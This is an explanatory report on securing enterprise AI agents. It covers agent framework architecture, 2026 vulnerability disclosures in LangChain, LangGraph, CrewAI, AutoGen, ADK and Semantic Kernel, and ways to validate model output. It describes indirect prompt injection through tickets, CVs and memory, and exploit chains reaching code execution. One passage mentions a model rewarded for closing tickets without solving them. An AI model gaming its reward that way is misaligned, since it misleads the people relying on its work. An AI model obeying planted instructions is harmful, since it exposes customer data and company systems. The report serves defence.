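# Security architecture for enterprise AI agents, and whether agent frameworks should treat model output as untrusted input

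## How an enterprise agent is connected to tools, databases and hosts

An enterprise AI agent is a large language model that a company has connected to its own software, so that the model's output can trigger database queries, emails, file changes and commands. When a language model is used by itself, a person reads its answer and decides what to do. In an agent, the output goes first to the agent framework, a software library that runs the loop between the model and its tools and carries out the model's requests. Well-known frameworks include LangChain's LangGraph, Microsoft's Semantic Kernel and Google's Agent Development Kit.

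Many companies already run such systems. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. In the survey, 56% said their agents work with internal applications or APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another), 44% with cloud infrastructure and 37% with data platforms. Only 15% said their organisation had no agents in production. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions. This is more of a reason for caution about the answers on how worried people are than about those on where agents run.

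Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and collected survey answers on 86 systems in production or pilot use for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). The agents had fairly limited autonomy: 68% took at most ten steps before a human stepped in, and 16 of the 20 interviewed teams had set the sequence of tasks in advance. Only 29 people answered the survey question about frameworks, and about 61% of them used an outside one, most often LangChain or LangGraph. Among the 20 interviewed teams, 17 had written their own loop. This difference matters less for security than it seems to, because a team that writes its own loop has written a small framework and must settle the same questions about what to do with the model's output.

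### An invented support agent

A hypothetical company sells software subscriptions and uses an agent on its help desk. The agent reads customer tickets, queries the customer database, sends email and runs small scripts, for instance to calculate a partial refund.

| Tool | What the model supplies | What happens | Whose rights apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read ticket | A ticket number | A customer's text comes in | The help-desk account |
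| Query database | A database query | The customer database runs it and returns rows | A database account |
| Send email | Recipient, subject and body | A message leaves the company | The support mailbox |
| Run script | Program code | A company machine executes it | The account that runs the agent |

This agent has more freedom than many real ones. Six of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed let their agents read data but not change anything. The agent also has three properties that *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an association of AI developers called the Frontier Model Forum, describes as dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Text that an attacker puts in a ticket could lead the agent to email customer records out of the company.

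### One request, step by step

Suppose a ticket arrives from a customer whose card statement shows two charges for March.

The framework first assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will read at this step. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex does this. The context includes a list of items, each with a role that indicates its weight. In descending order, the roles are "system", "developer", "user" and "assistant". The context also includes the name, description and arguments of each available tool. For the support agent, the context holds the company's instructions, the four tool definitions, the ticket and any notes from earlier conversations with this customer.

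The framework sends all this to the model. Software on the model's side converts the text into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text. The model produces further tokens one at a time, and the software converts these back into text. The framework receives either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. Here it might be a call to the database tool, with a query for the customer's March payments. The tool call is only text at this point, and nothing has happened to the database yet.

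Next the framework parses the call and looks up the name in the tool registry, a table that matches each tool name to a function. It then runs that function with the model's arguments. Programmers use the term "sink" for a point where data becomes action, such as a database query, a file path, a code evaluator or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). The function connects to the database with a credential, such as a password or an access token. This credential belongs to the company and doesn't show whether the query began with an employee, a mistake by the model or a sentence in a customer's ticket.

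The framework adds the returned rows to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text. Codex keeps the old context at the start of the new one, so a sentence from the ticket is still there at the tenth step. The loop continues until the model produces a message instead of a tool call, and Bolin notes that a single request could trigger hundreds of calls. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. In an early implementation, the model wrote this version as a summary, and later steps used it in place of the original conversation.

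### What each part can reach

The registry limits what a tool call can do, since a name with no entry has no function to run. The agent's developer does not always write every entry. Many agents get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). The July 2026 specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026) divides the work between a host, which is the agent application, a client, which sends the host's requests, and servers, which advertise what they offer. A server can expose tools that query databases, call APIs or perform computations. *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes these tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model's output triggers them without a person pressing a button for each one.

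An MCP server is a separate program with its own credentials and access. Codex has a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access, but Bolin points out that it covers only the shell tool that Codex supplies. Tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. A server can also change its list of tools during a conversation. Because tool descriptions go into the model's context, whoever runs the server can add text to that context.

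The vector store holds company documents, and often old tickets, cut into passages. It represents each passage as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so that the framework can fetch the passages closest to a question. The store sends nothing out, but if it holds old tickets, text that an outsider wrote last year can enter the agent's context today. Agents commonly use stored data. Of the fewer than 30 respondents who told Pan and colleagues about their data, 90% fed their agents from databases and 69% retrieved confidential or sensitive material.

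LangGraph saves a snapshot of the agent's state to a checkpoint store at each step, according to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, so that a run can resume after a crash, wait for a person's approval or go back to an earlier point. The store is usually a database such as Postgres or SQLite. To resume a run, the framework deserializes the snapshot, turning the stored bytes back into program objects. If the loader is unsafe, hostile bytes can run code during this step. Replaying from a checkpoint also runs the later steps again, including calls to the model and to outside APIs. Anyone who can write to the checkpoint store may therefore be able to attack the framework itself.

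A checkpoint belongs to one conversation. LangChain provides a separate long-term store for facts that should last across conversations, such as a customer's preferences, but text from outside sources can also persist in this kind of memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document that an agent retrieves during a routine web search can corrupt its memory and affect an unrelated session weeks later. MINJA, an experiment in that survey, injected records into agents' memory through queries alone, with a success rate of 98.2%. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) recounts a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Mac application. Instructions in an untrusted document could enter the saved memories and cause the application to send the user's conversations to an outside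 server. The fix added a check on which web addresses ChatGPT will contact.

A tool's credentials determine what it can access. In Baron's survey, which allowed multiple answers, 52% of respondents said their agents act under a workload identity (an account for a piece of software), 43% under a shared service account and 31% under a human user's identity. 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need, though most of them agreed only "somewhat", and this reflects their opinions rather than an audit of permissions. Adithyan RK (2026) gives a plausible reason for the excess in *AI agents are exposing a security gap*: a broad API key is the fastest way to get a demonstration working, and the agent then keeps the same permissions in production.

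All these connections go through the host process, the running program that contains the framework. It can read any files and open any network connections the operating system allows, and it often holds the credentials for the model, the database, the mailbox and the checkpoint store. A tool that runs inside the process has the same rights. If the support agent runs its scripts there, even a ten-line script that calculates refunds has access to every credential the agent holds.

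### Where outside text enters and action leaves

Untrusted text can reach the support agent through several less obvious routes besides the ticket, so a designer who checks only the ticket text leaves most of them open. The customer database contains fields that customers filled in themselves, such as a company name. The vector store returns old tickets, memory returns notes on past conversations, and MCP servers supply both tool descriptions and results.

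An agent affects other systems through its database queries, emails and scripts. Writes to memory or to the checkpoint store also count as actions, because a later run will act on them. The final message sometimes counts too. If the help-desk screen loads images automatically, a web address in the message can carry data to whoever owns the site. Chaining agents together adds another route. Adithyan RK gives the example of a model that summarises an untrusted document and passes the summary to a second agent with write access to a production system. The outsider who wrote the document then has some influence over that system, though nobody granted it.

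### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Older software had a version of this problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input such as a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries are a good remedy. The programmer fixes the command in advance, and the database treats whatever the user typed only as a value.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model does not distinguish between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. The company's instructions, the ticket and the database rows arrive as one stream of tokens, and the model continues the stream. Role labels do not change this, because they are tokens too. Training can make a model favour text with a "system" label over text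 in a ticket, which makes a planted instruction less likely to work but does not guarantee that it will fail.

Training the model to ignore every instruction in outside material would not help either. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that users often want an agent to pick up new instructions as it works; tool documentation, for example, has to influence what the agent does. When a ticket asks the support agent for a copy of an invoice, that is an instruction in an outsider's text, and the agent's job is to act on it. A ticket that asks for another customer's invoice looks much the same. The difference lies in who wrote the ticket and what that person has a right to see, and the model cannot establish either from the wording.

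### Why the output may be harmful

Prompt injection, a term dating from 2022, is text that leads a model to follow instructions from someone other than its user or operator. The injection is direct when the attacker types the text to the agent, and indirect when the agent reads it in a web page, document or tool result. David C gives the example of a CV with hidden instructions for a recruiter's system to approve the candidate. The support agent is exposed by design because it reads tickets that anyone can open.

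A model can cause damage by mistake, without an attacker. It may put the wrong customer number in a query, or leave out the condition that limits a change to one row. The Frontier Model Forum warns that errors compound over a workflow with many steps. Practitioners seem to feel this problem most. Of those who ranked their challenges for Pan and colleagues, 38% put first core technical performance, which includes reliability, and the teams interviewed gave quality and correctness priority over security.

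A model may also pursue goals that neither the user nor the company set. Training reinforces whatever behavior scored well, which can differ from what the company wants. For example, a model rewarded in training for closing tickets might close them without solving anything. Chu's classification includes this kind of harm, which a filter on the agent's input can't catch because there is no planted text.

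The effects of these causes overlap more than their remedies do. A detector for planted instructions won't catch a wrong customer number, but a check on the query itself works whatever the cause. For example, the check can confirm that the query touches only the account of the customer who opened the ticket.

### The question of trust

A trust boundary is a line in a system where data passes from a less trusted part to a more trusted one, which makes it a natural place for checks. In an ordinary web application, it runs between the visitor's browser and the company's server. Programmers treat everything that crosses it as untrusted input, meaning data that an attacker may have chosen and that the program must check before acting on it. The trusted computing base is the set of parts that must work correctly for the system to be secure. Least privilege is the principle that a component should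 get only the rights it needs for its current task.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate access on behalf of someone who lacks that access. The support agent can become one because it can read every customer's record, while the person writing the ticket cannot. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to plan for the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. Christodorescu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by considering the trusted computing base. If the framework carries out whatever the model emits, the model is part of that base, and a guard that refuses forbidden actions 99% of the time leaves the other 1% for an attacker to exploit.

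A framework author could reasonably treat the model's output as internal data, because the company chose the model and wrote its instructions. Checks also take work to write, slow the agent down and sometimes block legitimate requests. Adithyan RK argues that these risks would persist under a more capable and better-aligned model because they sit in the surrounding system. That is right about the broad credentials but overstated for the rest, since a model that makes fewer mistakes and follows planted text less often does lower the risk. Still, in 2026 security researchers disclosed flaws in several widely used frameworks, and some of these flaws arose because the framework had trusted the model's output. This raises the question of whether a framework should treat its own model's output as a web server treats a form from a stranger and, if so, which checks work, what their drawbacks are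 and who should run them.

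## What the 2026 disclosures found in agent frameworks

On 5 August 2026, Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point presented eleven vulnerabilities in agent frameworks at the Black Hat USA security conference in Las Vegas. *The Runtime Is the Bug* (2026), which draws on The Register's report of the talk, names six affected frameworks: LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen, Microsoft Agent Framework and Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). CrewAI and AutoGen are open-source frameworks for systems in which several agents work together, and Microsoft Agent Framework is AutoGen's successor.

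Most of the flaws belong to classes that security teams have known about for decades. Besides insecure deserialization, these include path traversal, where a file name leads outside the intended folder; server-side request forgery, where an attacker gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf; and use-after-free, where a program keeps using memory it has released.

Tal gave a count higher than eleven in Claroty's *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*, a podcast interview recorded after the conference. Tal spoke of 21 findings and 12 CVEs (public identifiers for specific vulnerabilities) from about a year of work. That total includes research on Cloudflare, which runs code that agents write and was the subject of a separate talk.

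The AI security vendor Straiker listed the session as "No tools required: Post-injection exploitation across AI agent frameworks". "Post-injection" means that the researchers assumed a prompt injection had succeeded and studied what an attacker could do next. Tal told Claroty that earlier work had mostly targeted badly designed tools, which put only the agents with those tools at risk, whereas a flaw in the framework could affect every agent built on it. The published details support this for LangChain, but less so for other frameworks. The best-documented flaws in CrewAI involve one particular tool, and those in LangGraph can be exploited only if an application exposes one particular function.

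### Flaws that model output could trigger

The clearest case is CVE-2025-68664 in LangChain, the older framework that LangGraph builds on. Porat reported it on 4 December 2025, and it is rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to Security Affairs' *LangChain core vulnerability allows prompt injection and data exposure*. Porat was then at Cyata, a start-up that Check Point has since bought.

LangChain can save an agent's state as JSON, a text format for structured data. It marks its own objects with a reserved key so that the loader rebuilds them as objects. If ordinary data contains the same key, the saving function has to escape it, altering it so that the loader reads it as plain data. Two saving functions left out this step, according to LangChain's GitHub advisory, *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025). The loader could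 therefore turn a user's data into a LangChain object.

This data can arrive through the model. Tal explained to Claroty that an attacker can ask the agent to call a tool with certain arguments, and that the harm comes later, when the framework saves the call and loads it again. The tool can be harmless and the request doesn't look malicious, so a prompt injection filter may not stop it. Hive Pro's *LangGrinch*, which takes its title from Porat's name for the flaw, lists both model output and user input as routes.

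It is less clear how much damage the flaw could do. LangChain's advisory concerns the theft of secrets, and Hive Pro mentions secrets in environment variables, where developers often keep API keys. In the podcast, Tal described a LangChain flaw of this kind as remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on the server. But Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, writes that the JSON loading examined in the earlier research "does not lead to code execution". Tal may have had a later finding in mind. For CVE-2025-68664, theft of secrets is better supported than remote code execution, and such theft is serious if the agent holds the keys to a customer database.

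The flaw can be fixed reliably, as SQL injection can. A JSON loader follows fixed rules, unlike a language model, so LangChain could escape the key to ensure that the loader treats any saved model output as data.

Microsoft Agent Framework had a related problem in its checkpoints. *The Runtime Is the Bug* describes how prompt-injected content from one user could put a hostile payload into the saved state. When a second user rewound the session, the framework deserialized that state and the payload could run on the server. On a help desk, the first user might be a customer and the second an employee doing a routine rewind. A check on the employee's messages would find nothing wrong.

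On 30 March 2026, CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, disclosed four flaws in CrewAI in *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026). An attacker who can interact with a CrewAI agent may be able to use prompt injection to chain the four flaws if the agent has the Code Interpreter Tool, which runs Python code. The tool normally runs the code in a Docker container, a common kind of sandbox. If it cannot reach Docker, it falls back to SandboxPython, and SecurityWeek reports that this could let an attacker execute code through calls to lower-level functions. A developer who chose the tool for its sandbox may not notice that the sandbox has changed.

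CERT/CC traces only this flaw directly to the tool and attributes the other three to default settings in CrewAI and its Docker images, but SecurityWeek describes all four as dependent on the tool. A team that doesn't use the tool should probably update anyway, since it may still have the unsafe defaults.

### Flaws that ordinary input could trigger

The LangGraph chain, which Porat published on 11 June 2026, did not depend on the model. It began with `get_state_history()`, a function that retrieves an agent's earlier checkpoints and accepts a filter, such as one that shows only a single user's checkpoints. With SQLite, LangGraph passed the filter's values as parameters but inserted its field names directly into the database command, which allowed SQL injection. If an application let users choose those names, an attacker could change the command and the checkpoint data it returned.

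The second flaw was in the checkpoint loader. LangGraph stored checkpoints in MessagePack, a compact format, and had added its own extension for rebuilding Python objects. The loader did not restrict which functions the stored data could call, so an attacker who could supply false checkpoint data could run code on the server.

According to Porat, this chain works only if a team hosts LangGraph itself, uses SQLite for checkpoints and exposes `get_state_history()` with a user-controlled filter. A similar injection flaw affected Redis under the same conditions. LangChain's managed service uses PostgreSQL, so the chain does not work there. An attacker can do little with the deserialization flaw alone, because they first need a way to introduce hostile data. The Hacker News (2026) gives severity scores of 6.8 for the deserialization flaw and 6.5 for the Redis injection. A team that patches only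 the highest-scoring flaws could easily put off fixing one that is serious when combined with another.

An attacker who succeeded would control the host process and could use everything it holds. Check Point lists API keys, past conversations, customer records and a way into the company's network. It also notes that self-hosted LangGraph has no built-in authentication, so the company has to put its own login check in front of the server.

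CrewAI had another flaw in how it read PDF files. It extracted text with a library function whose name suggested it did nothing else. Tal told Claroty that the function also processed images, fonts and other parts of the file, and that the vulnerable parser had existed since 2005. An attacker would only need the agent to open a hostile document. Checks on the model's later output would come too late, because the attack happens during parsing.

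In June 2026, Microsoft described AutoJack, a flaw its researchers had found in AutoGen Studio, a prototyping interface for AutoGen. AutoGen Studio's service for starting MCP servers accepted connections from the developer's machine without a login and did not limit which programs a connection could start. If a web-browsing agent on the same machine opened a hostile page, code in that page could connect to the service and start a program under the developer's account.

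The service checked where connections came from, which would have stopped a page in a person's ordinary browser from connecting. The check failed against the agent because it treated the agent's browser as local. Planted text might lead the agent to the page, but the damaging command came from the page's code and did not pass through the model.

Very few people can have been exposed to AutoJack, because the vulnerable component was never in a release on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages. Only developers who built AutoGen Studio from its main branch on GitHub during a limited period had it. Microsoft's team fixed the flaw by requiring authentication and storing the settings for launching programs on the server, so that a connection cannot supply its own. Microsoft also advises developers to treat "any tool parameter that is reachable from model output as attacker controlled".

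The finding about Google's ADK is harder to classify. *The Runtime Is the Bug* describes a development component that could write files, so generated Python might run when the program imported it and expose credentials. Callahan (2026), in *Check Point Finds 11 Flaws Across Every Major Agent Framework*, adds that outsiders could reach this component without logging in, and that a standard deployment command published it to the cloud. These further details need more caution because Callahan's article appears to be machine-written. If they are right, Google had to fix both a missing login check and too much trust in generated code.

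### Sorting the flaws by the source of the hostile data

The table sorts the flaws by whether hostile data reached the framework through the model's output or through ordinary application input. Ordinary input here includes documents and web pages that trigger a flaw without passing through the model.

| Flaw | Source of the hostile data | Main conditions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, CVE-2025-68664 | Model output or user input | The application saves and reloads the data | Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 |
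| Microsoft Agent Framework checkpoints | Probably model output, after prompt injection | A second user rewinds the session | Microsoft reworked how the framework saves state |
| CrewAI, four flaws including CVE-2026-2275 | Model output, after prompt injection | The agent has the Code Interpreter Tool | Vendor's statement covers only some of the flaws |
| Google ADK development assistant | Both an outside request and generated code | An outsider can reach the assistant | Google made changes, which Callahan calls partial |
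| LangGraph with SQLite, CVE-2025-67644 and CVE-2026-28277 | Application input | Self-hosted, with a history filter that users control | `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` 3.0.1 and `langgraph` 1.0.10 |
| LangGraph with Redis, CVE-2026-27022 | Application input | The same, with Redis | `langgraph-checkpoint-redis` 1.0.2 |
| CrewAI's PDF parser | Application input, in a document | The agent opens a hostile PDF | Tal named no fixed version |
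| AutoGen Studio (AutoJack) | Application input, in a web page | A development build and a browsing agent on one machine | Builds from commit b047730 onward |

Model output could also trigger two 2026 flaws in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel. In another group of flaws, disclosed in August 2026, the dispatcher that carries out tool calls did not check that a call had come from the model. ThreatCluster's *CoreBreak Vulnerability Exposes AI Agent Frameworks to Unauthorized Tool Use* lists fixes from Google and AWS in July.

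Requiring frameworks to treat model output as untrusted would have helped with LangChain, CrewAI's code tool and probably Microsoft's checkpoints. It would not have prevented the LangGraph chain, in which the programmers had failed to apply the long-standing rule that user input is untrusted. This is some evidence against the idea that agent frameworks mainly need a new kind of security.

The division also depends on how a developer connects the parts. Suppose the support agent had a tool for searching old conversations, and the model filled in the search filter. If the tool passed that filter to `get_state_history()`, the same LangGraph flaw would be reachable through model output, without any change to LangGraph. Framework developers can't know in advance which applications will do this. A check at the sink, such as a query that never treats a field name as a command, protects an application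 whether or not the filter comes from a model. *The Runtime Is the Bug* reaches a similar conclusion and groups these cases by the evaluator, query, file path or deserializer where the data ends up.

### How the vendors responded

Porat reported all three LangGraph flaws on 19 November 2025. LangChain released a fix for the SQLite injection three weeks later, which was enough to break the chain. The Redis fix followed on 20 February 2026 and the deserialization fix on 5 March. Porat praises the quick response to the first flaw, and fixing it first made sense because the injection gave an attacker access to the unsafe loader. Until the March fix, an attacker who found another way to write to the checkpoint store could still exploit the loader.

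LangChain also fixed weak points that Porat had found in the SQLite and PostgreSQL code. The programmers had labeled certain inputs as whole numbers and pasted them into database commands. Python does not enforce such labels when a program runs, so text could get through instead.

According to CERT/CC, the vendor's statement addressed only some of the four CrewAI flaws. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting crewai package* (2026) lists versions before 1.14.0 as affected by one of them, CVE-2026-2286. Upgrading to 1.14.0 therefore fixes the request forgery flaw, but a team can't assume it fixes the other three.

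Google at first disputed the ADK finding but later made changes and paid a $3,133.70 bounty. *The Runtime Is the Bug* attributes this account to The Register and reports finding no Google advisory that confirms the whole sequence. Check Point and the press reported that the finding still had no CVE on 6 August.

Microsoft paid $10,000 for the checkpoint flaw and told The Register that it had hardened the framework against the demonstrated attack. It did not issue a CVE because the framework was not generally available when the researchers reported the problem. Uvik, a software company, dates general availability to April 2026. Microsoft's reason is partly fair, since few companies should have been running a preview in production. But some companies do build on previews, and a team still using an old version would have had no CVE identifier to search for.

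Callahan puts total bounties at $17,133.70, which leaves $4,000 for everything other than the Google and Microsoft findings. Bounties depend on each company's payment rules as well as the severity of the flaw, so the gap between Google's payment and Microsoft's is weak evidence of which flaw was worse.

Cloudflare's response shows more clearly why a missing CVE identifier matters. Check Point Research's *Threat Intelligence News* (2026) reports that Cloudflare's Code Mode, which lets agents write programs that call tools, inherited five vulnerabilities from workerd, the software underneath it. These could allow code to escape its sandbox and expose other customers' data. Cloudflare rated two of the flaws critical and fixed its own service. Tal told Claroty that the company paid generous bounties but had a policy of issuing no CVEs or advisories for the project. Cloudflare's own customers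 did not have to do anything, but companies that run workerd themselves and stayed on a version from before the June 2026 fix would have found no warning in the release notes.

*The Runtime Is the Bug* notes that security scanners read vendors' advisories and package data as well as CVEs. But scanners often use the CVE number to match a warning to the software a company has installed. Disclosure practice also varies. In April 2026, The Next Web reported that Aonan Guan had found that coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub could leak secrets. None of the three findings had a CVE or a public advisory at that point. By August, Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code had received CVEs for flaws that could lead to code execution and the theft of API keys. The Gemini CLI flaw had the maximum severity score of 10.

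Tal said that most of the framework flaws were simple to fix, often by adding a missing check or correcting a calculation. Microsoft's change to serialization was the main exception. The effort of repair therefore does not seem to be a strong reason to leave such checks out, at least at the points these researchers examined. Repairs may take more work where a check has to cover whether an action is appropriate as well as whether the data has a safe form.

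### Evidence of real attacks

The published findings come from researchers who tested the frameworks, and they include no confirmed attack on a company. *The Runtime Is the Bug* notes that GitHub's advisory for LangGraph's deserialization flaw records no known exploitation. MITRE's *CVE-2025-68664* (2025) tags LangChain's advisory "exploit", a label for pages that describe how to exploit a flaw, whether or not anyone has used it against a victim.

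Snyk also gives CrewAI's request-forgery flaw a score of 0.06% in the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within the next 30 days. The estimate is based on data from past attacks, so it may be less reliable for agent frameworks, which are a recent target.

Download counts give only a rough idea of exposure. Check Point reports about 46.5 million downloads of LangGraph in a month, and Tal put LangChain's figure at around 300 million. But a company's automated tests may download the same package many times a day, and a developer who tries a framework once also adds to the total. Even a real deployment may not meet the conditions for an attack. The LangGraph chain works only if the application uses the right database and exposes the right function with an unprotected filter, and Porat gives no estimate of how many applications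 did. Pan and colleagues also found that many teams write their own loop, which is another reason not to treat downloads as a count of vulnerable companies.

Check Point has a commercial interest too. Its post on LangGraph recommends its own products for agent security and warns that the flaw could give an attacker "complete control of your AI infrastructure", which is a reasonable description of code execution on the server. The post also says that LangGraph "powers AI agents across thousands of production environments", which a reader could easily mistake for the number at risk. The technical findings are better supported than that impression, because LangChain confirmed the flaws and released fixes.

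The lack of reported attacks is only modestly reassuring. An attack through a chat message might leave little evidence beyond a normal-looking conversation, and a company might trace stolen data to a leaked key without learning how the key leaked. Patches also protect only those who install them, and many applications stay on the same package versions for months.

There is also some evidence that the flaws were not hard to find. Several researchers were examining LangGraph in November and December 2025, and others besides Porat independently found both the SQLite injection and the unsafe loader, so attackers presumably could have too. Tal told Claroty that nearly every framework the team examined had a significant flaw, though the team examined only a small group of popular frameworks, chosen by people looking for flaws.

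AI models can now find and repair many such vulnerabilities, which should help maintainers. Tal expects most important software projects to take one to three years to make this routine, and had seen it in almost none of the projects the team audited. Attackers can use similar models in the meantime.

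## Checking model output before it reaches code, queries, files or a shell

A check just before the sink would have stopped many of these flaws. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used guidance on software security, covers the lack of such a check in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, which defines the problem as insufficient validation, sanitisation and handling of a language model's output before it goes to other components. Anyone who can influence the prompt can influence the output, so an application that passes the output on unchecked gives that person indirect access to those components.

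OWASP's first recommendation is to treat the model like any other user and validate what it sends to backend functions. It also recommends parameterised queries, logging that can reveal unusual output, and encoding suited to where the output will appear. Encoding matters for the support agent because its replies appear in the help desk's browser. If the application encodes characters with a special meaning in web pages, the browser displays a script in the reply as text instead of running it.

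OWASP gives no measurements of how well these steps work for agents. Most of the evidence for them comes from ordinary web applications, where programmers have used them for decades.

### From a tool call to an action

Suppose the support agent's developer replaces the tool that runs any database query with a narrower one. The new tool takes a customer number and a month, and returns that customer's payments. The model has just produced the text of a call to this tool.

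The framework first parses the model's output into a tool name and named arguments, and rejects it if parsing fails. MITRE's guidance on input validation recommends a separate parsing layer between raw input and the program's internal data, because scattering parsing code through a program makes errors and inconsistencies more likely. A framework that guesses the intended meaning of a malformed call weakens this layer, because another component may interpret the call differently.

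The name then has to match exactly one function in the registry. In the Model Context Protocol specification, tool names are unique only within a single server, so two servers can both offer a tool called "search". *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide from the US National Security Agency, describes software that looked up tool names automatically in public registries or local modules, so attackers could use a matching name to get their own code loaded. A prefix that identifies the server keeps tool names distinct, provided the company assigns the prefix itself, because servers can also share names.

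Next, the framework checks the arguments against the tool's schema, which lists the expected fields and their types. Here the customer number must be a whole number and the month must have the form 2026-03. MCP uses JSON Schema, which allows unlisted fields by default, so the schema should explicitly forbid them. Some model providers can restrict a model's output to what fits a schema. This reduces malformed calls, but a malicious value can still fit the schema.

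The tool then checks the values against its own limits. *Input validation*, a page on MDN, a reference site for web developers, distinguishes syntactic validation, which checks the input's form, from semantic validation, which checks its meaning. For example, "2026-13" has the right form for a month but is not a real one. The NSA also recommends checking for missing fields, excessive sizes and values that don't make sense in the context where the program will use them. It gives the example of a mathematical tool whose input and output look valid, so a developer who checks only the main argument would miss a "context" parameter that causes the program to read or write files.

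MCP sends these failures back to the model so that it can correct the call and try again. This helps when the model has made an ordinary mistake, but it also gives an attacker who is steering the model another attempt. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, because attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works.

If an argument names a file, the program resolves the name to its canonical form, which is the full path the operating system will use, and then compares that path with an allowlist of folders. It resolves the name first because a relative name or a link can point somewhere other than its text suggests.

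Finally, the tool passes the value to the sink as data. This step is necessary even after the others because, as OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* warns, validated data is not necessarily safe to build into a query. For example, the surname O'Brien is valid, but its apostrophe has a meaning in SQL.

### The right form for each sink

| Sink | Form to avoid | Form to use |
|---|---|---|
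| Database query | A command assembled from pieces of text | A fixed command, with values passed as parameters |
| File path | The path as the model wrote it | A resolved path inside a permitted folder |
| Shell | One string for the shell to interpret | A fixed program with separate arguments and no shell |
| Deserializer | A loader that can rebuild any object | Plain data, or a loader limited to named types |
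| Code evaluator | Code text with the model's value inserted | Ordinary code that receives the value as an argument |

Parameterised queries protect values but not table names, column names or sort direction, which databases do not accept as parameters. For these, OWASP recommends choosing from names already written in the code, or turning the input into a true-or-false value that selects the sort order. The SQL injection in LangGraph came through such field names. OWASP strongly discourages escaping all input instead, because that method depends on each database's details and can't be guaranteed to work.

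The advice to use parameters for every database operation that involves model output has a larger gap. Parameters help only if the developer has written the command. In the support agent's original tool, the model wrote the whole query, so there was no separate value to pass as a parameter. The same problem appears in one scenario in OWASP's guidance, where a user asks a chat feature for a query that deletes every table and the application runs it. The whole query is valid SQL. Narrow tools remove the problem but are less flexible. A help desk can probably manage with ten fixed queries, but an agent that answers analysts' unforeseen questions can't.

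For the shell, OWASP's *5.3.8 The application protects against OS command injection* requires parameterised or properly encoded system calls at all three levels of its verification standard. Anton and Manico show the usual form in *OS Command Injection Defense Cheat Sheet*, with a trusted program named in the code and each argument listed separately, so the shell has no text to interpret. But as 0xn3va points out in *Command Injection*, the program may still read an argument as an option that changes what it does. Many programs accept a double hyphen to mark the end of the options, and a developer can place one before the model's value.

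For deserializers, OWASP's *Validate All Inputs* recommends integrity checks on the stored bytes, strict limits on types before the program creates any object, and running the loader with minimal privileges. Checking the finished object is too late, because creating it may already have run code. An integrity check can show that the company's own software wrote the bytes, but in the LangChain flaw the framework itself saved the hostile data, so that check would not have helped and the limit on types is more important.

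These forms give little protection when a tool exists to run code the model writes, such as the support agent's refund scripts. That code has to reach an evaluator, so the protection has to come from a sandbox around the evaluator.

### Two flaws in Semantic Kernel

In May 2026, Microsoft described the two flaws that its researchers had found in Semantic Kernel. Microsoft had already released fixes.

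CVE-2026-26030 was in the framework's search function. Microsoft's researchers demonstrated it with an agent that found hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called the search tool with "Paris" as the city. The framework inserted this value into a line of Python and evaluated the line to filter the records, so a hostile value could run as code on the host. To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed a way to influence what the model read, and the agent had to use the Search Plugin with the In-Memory Vector Store and its default filter.

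The framework's developers had anticipated the danger and added a validator that checked the line before it was evaluated. The validator broke the line down into individual operations, confirmed that it was a single expression of the expected kind, and rejected it if it used any name on a list of dangerous ones. The framework then ran the expression without Python's built-in functions. Microsoft's researchers got past these defenses because the list omitted some dangerous names and Python is flexible enough that a program can often reach a forbidden operation by another route.

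Version 1.39.4 of the Python package replaced this with four layers of protection. Three are allowlists. The validator now permits only certain kinds of operation, such as comparisons, arithmetic and fixed values, and only calls to approved functions. The only variable an expression may name is the record it is filtering. The fourth layer is a blocklist of attributes that lead into Python's internals, and GitLab's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) links to the change that added it. A gap in this blocklist should matter less than before, because an attacker would also have to get through the allowlists.

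Judging by Microsoft's description, the framework still evaluates the filter as code. A search by city needs only one comparison, which ordinary code can make without evaluating text as code. Microsoft probably kept the expressions to allow more complex filters, but a framework can let developers write the expression and still pass the model's value separately as data. For teams that can't upgrade, MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) advises against using this store in production.

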